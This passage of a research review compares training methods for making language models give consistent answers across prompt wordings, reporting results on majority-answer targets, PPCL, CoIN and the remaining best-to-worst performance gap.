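Hejabi and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer. If 9 of 15 prompts give one answer and 6 give another, agreement is (9 × 8 + 6 × 5)/(15 × 14), or 49%. The table shows the average changes, in points, after training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of 11 datasets without their labels.

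| Training loss | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| Majority answer as target | +11.7 | +8.4 | −3.1 |
| Majority answer and alignment term | +11.6 | +8.9 | −3.3 |

Training on the majority answer produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding the alignment term, which directly compares wordings, left average agreement unchanged, raised it on only 5 of the 11 datasets, and added about half a point of F1. Training on one target for every wording is paraphrase augmentation with a guessed label, so these results are further evidence that the target matters more than the penalty for differences between wordings.

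The majority answer is often wrong. On validation examples where one existed, its F1 averaged 59.5%, and it was least reliable on CB, WiC and WSC, a dataset about what a pronoun refers to. On WiC, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5% to 10.0%, in line with the last row of the JS table. HellaSwag and the first round of ANLI contributed more than half of the average F1 gain.

#### New prompt formats and new datasets

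To test whether the method helps with prompts outside the training set, Hejabi and colleagues held out five formats each of RTE and the three ANLI rounds. For RTE, which has ten formats, they trained on the other five. For ANLI, which has 15, they trained on five and then on ten. Performance and agreement on the held-out formats generally rose with the number of training formats, and the spread between formats narrowed. However, performance on the third round of ANLI dipped slightly at ten.

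They also report results for training on every format, ten for RTE and 15 for ANLI, but these runs include the held-out formats, so they don't test unfamiliar wording. The clean evidence comes from comparing the original model with training on five formats and, for ANLI, training on five formats with training on ten. It shows that training on some wordings helped with others, but not that the alignment term was responsible, because the only baseline was the original model.

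Training on one dataset also improved results on others. Across 80 pairs of training and test datasets, mean F1 rose in 74 and agreement in 64, with average gains of about 7.5 points in both. Hejabi and colleagues left out CB, WSC and WiC as training datasets because the method had worked poorly on them, so the average gains are higher than a developer should expect from an arbitrary training dataset.

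### The 2026 comparison

Each of these methods was tested with its own models, data and baseline, so their gains can't be ranked. Sadrieh and Štefánik included PPCL and CoIN in the experiment that compared the batch schedules, with the same four models, 48 tuning datasets and 11 held-out datasets. The fairest baseline is ordinary shuffled tuning on the shared-answer templates, because PPCL and CoIN can use only those templates. The table shows how many Rouge-L points each method scored above or below that baseline, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as a multiple of the baseline's.

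| Model | PPCL, mean | PPCL, worst template | PPCL, learning rate | CoIN, mean | CoIN, worst template | CoIN, learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −2.8 | −4.8 | 0.3× | −2.0 | −2.4 | 1.7× |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.6× | −2.0 | −0.9 | 1.4× |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.4 | +0.3 | 1× | +1.0 | +0.3 | 5× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.5 | −0.3 | 2× | +0.9 | +5.7 | 1.8× |

Averaged over the four models, both methods had a mean score about half a point below the baseline. On the worst template, PPCL scored about a point below the baseline and CoIN slightly above it. On average, both methods beat tuning on a single template, as did ordinary tuning on several templates.

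The clearest success is CoIN's worst-template score of 0.530 on Llama 3.1 8B. No other multi-template method exceeded the single-template model's 0.519. PPCL also did well on this model under rank classification, with a mean accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for shuffling all the templates.

Differences in learning rate make these successes harder to interpret. Sadrieh and Štefánik selected a rate for each method and model in short trial runs, and Sadrieh selected the rate for ordinary tuning on single-template data and reused it for the multi-template runs. The clearest gains, PPCL on Llama 3.1 8B and CoIN on both 8-billion-parameter models, came with rates about two to five times the baseline's. The gains could come from the larger steps rather than from the extra objective. Running the baseline at the same rates would settle this.

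The thesis and the later paper also report conflicting results for PPCL. Sadrieh reports that PPCL did worse on both Qwen models than tuning on each dataset's first template, whereas in the paper it did better than single-template tuning on both. As with the batch schedules, differences of a point or two may disappear if the training runs are repeated.

### Why the objectives did not help on new tasks

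An extra objective can fail because training does not achieve it, or because achieving it does not improve the answers. Sadrieh and Štefánik distinguished between these explanations by measuring, after training, the quantity that each method penalizes.

For PPCL, the JS divergence between templates was measured at the first token of the answer. The "familiar" columns show new examples in the templates used for tuning, and the "held-out" columns show new tasks with their own templates.

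| Model | One template, familiar | All templates, familiar | PPCL, familiar | One template, held-out | All templates, held-out | PPCL, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.109 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.145 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

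On familiar tasks, ordinary tuning on all templates cut the divergence to between a fifth and two fifths of its single-template value. PPCL reduced it further on both Llama models, by 16% and 23%, but hardly changed it on the larger Qwen model and raised it on the smaller one. On held-out tasks, PPCL gave slightly lower divergence than ordinary tuning on the two larger models and higher divergence on the two smaller ones. Every held-out value is close to or above 0.063, the divergence between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 in the worked example.

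Like PPCL, ordinary tuning on all templates transferred poorly. It did not reduce the divergence on held-out tasks for the two small models, and for Llama 3.2 1B the divergence rose. Agreement seems to depend largely on whether the model was trained on the particular tasks and templates, whichever loss the developer uses.

CoIN achieved its objective much more clearly. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar the model's states were for rewordings of one example than for different examples. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the difference on held-out tasks was 0.74 to 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.063 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, CoIN was at most 0.03 ahead on the Qwen models and behind the best ordinary schedules on the Llama models.

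A plausible reason is that, by the last answer token, the model has already processed the correct answer, which is the same for an example and its positive and different for its negatives. The model can therefore lower the contrastive loss by encoding the answer word, without getting better at recognizing that two instructions mean the same thing. When a user asks a question, the model has to generate the answer before that token exists.

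Sadrieh tested this by applying CoIN's loss at the last prompt token instead. On the two small models, the difference at that token rose from 0.21 to 0.61 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.61 for Qwen. But Rouge-L on held-out tasks fell by 0.4 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen, and solvable-only local variance stayed the same or got slightly worse, so applying the loss at the wrong token was not the only problem.

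Across methods, models that separated meanings better at the prompt also tended to score higher (average rank correlation 0.38). The experiment suggests that this separation is a side effect of good tuning rather than its cause.

Poor transfer to new tasks can't be the whole explanation either. Even on familiar tasks, where PPCL did reduce divergence on the Llama models, neither objective beat ordinary tuning with several templates for most models. Lower divergence on these tasks correlated with lower variance across wordings (rank correlation 0.71), but only weakly with higher scores.

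The two test sets also leave out the most relevant case, a familiar task in a new template. The CoIN and Flip-Flop Consistency papers reported gains in this case, so their findings don't necessarily conflict with the 2026 results. Tuning without one template per dataset, then testing on that template, would show whether the penalties help where template overfitting would be expected to hurt performance.

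### The gap that remains

The models remained sensitive to prompt wording under every method. Sadrieh and Štefánik report a remaining best-to-worst gap of 40–57% of average performance across methods, with results averaged over models. Sadrieh's thesis instead compares models, and the gap ranges from 34% for Llama 3.1 8B to 57% for Llama 3.2 1B.

The upper end of the paper's range belongs to tuning on one template. Recalculating the gap from the published scores gives these approximate values:

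| Training method | Best-to-worst gap as a share of the mean score |
|---|---|
| One template | 56% |
| All templates, shuffled | 45% |
| One template per batch | 42% |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 40% |
| PPCL | 47% |
| CoIN | 43% |

Adding templates removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the relative gap, and the special objectives did no better. Part of the remaining gap is due to chance, which inflates best-to-worst gaps on small test sets such as CB.

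### How far do the negative results reach?

Sadrieh and Štefánik tested one method from each family, and the methods they left out differ in ways that could matter. The soft-prompt method can't damage the model's existing parameters, and Flip-Flop Consistency doesn't need labels. But the PPCL result has independent support, since the consistency penalty also made adapter tuning worse in Seleznyov and colleagues' study of formatting changes.

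Untuned loss weights are a less convincing explanation for PPCL's weak results than for CoIN's. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried four values of PPCL's weight on each of the two small models. On Qwen3 0.6B, weights of 0.1 and 1 both gave a mean score of 0.509, while 10 gave 0.495 and 100 gave 0.353. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 did not improve the score, so an excessive weight does not explain PPCL's weak results on that model. For CoIN, they used the temperature and maximum weight that had suited Alpaca in the original paper, without tuning them. CoIN did change the states it targets, but a different temperature might have done so with less harm to the scores.

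The largest models in the comparison had 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear which way the results would change with larger ones. Larger models tend to vary less between wordings on average, so a penalty for inconsistent answers would have less to correct. But CoIN and PPCL helped 8-billion-parameter models most, although the learning rates may explain that.

The most important limit is the reliance on short answers. When the target is a single word, cross-entropy already specifies almost everything about the output, so a consistency term adds little. An open question such as how to word a complaint has many good answers, and training each paraphrase on one reference text penalizes the other good answers. A term that rewards agreement in meaning could help, but PPCL's average over output tokens would measure this agreement poorly, because two very different letters can use similar words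 overall. Flip-Flop Consistency would need a new way to count votes, since two long answers are rarely identical.
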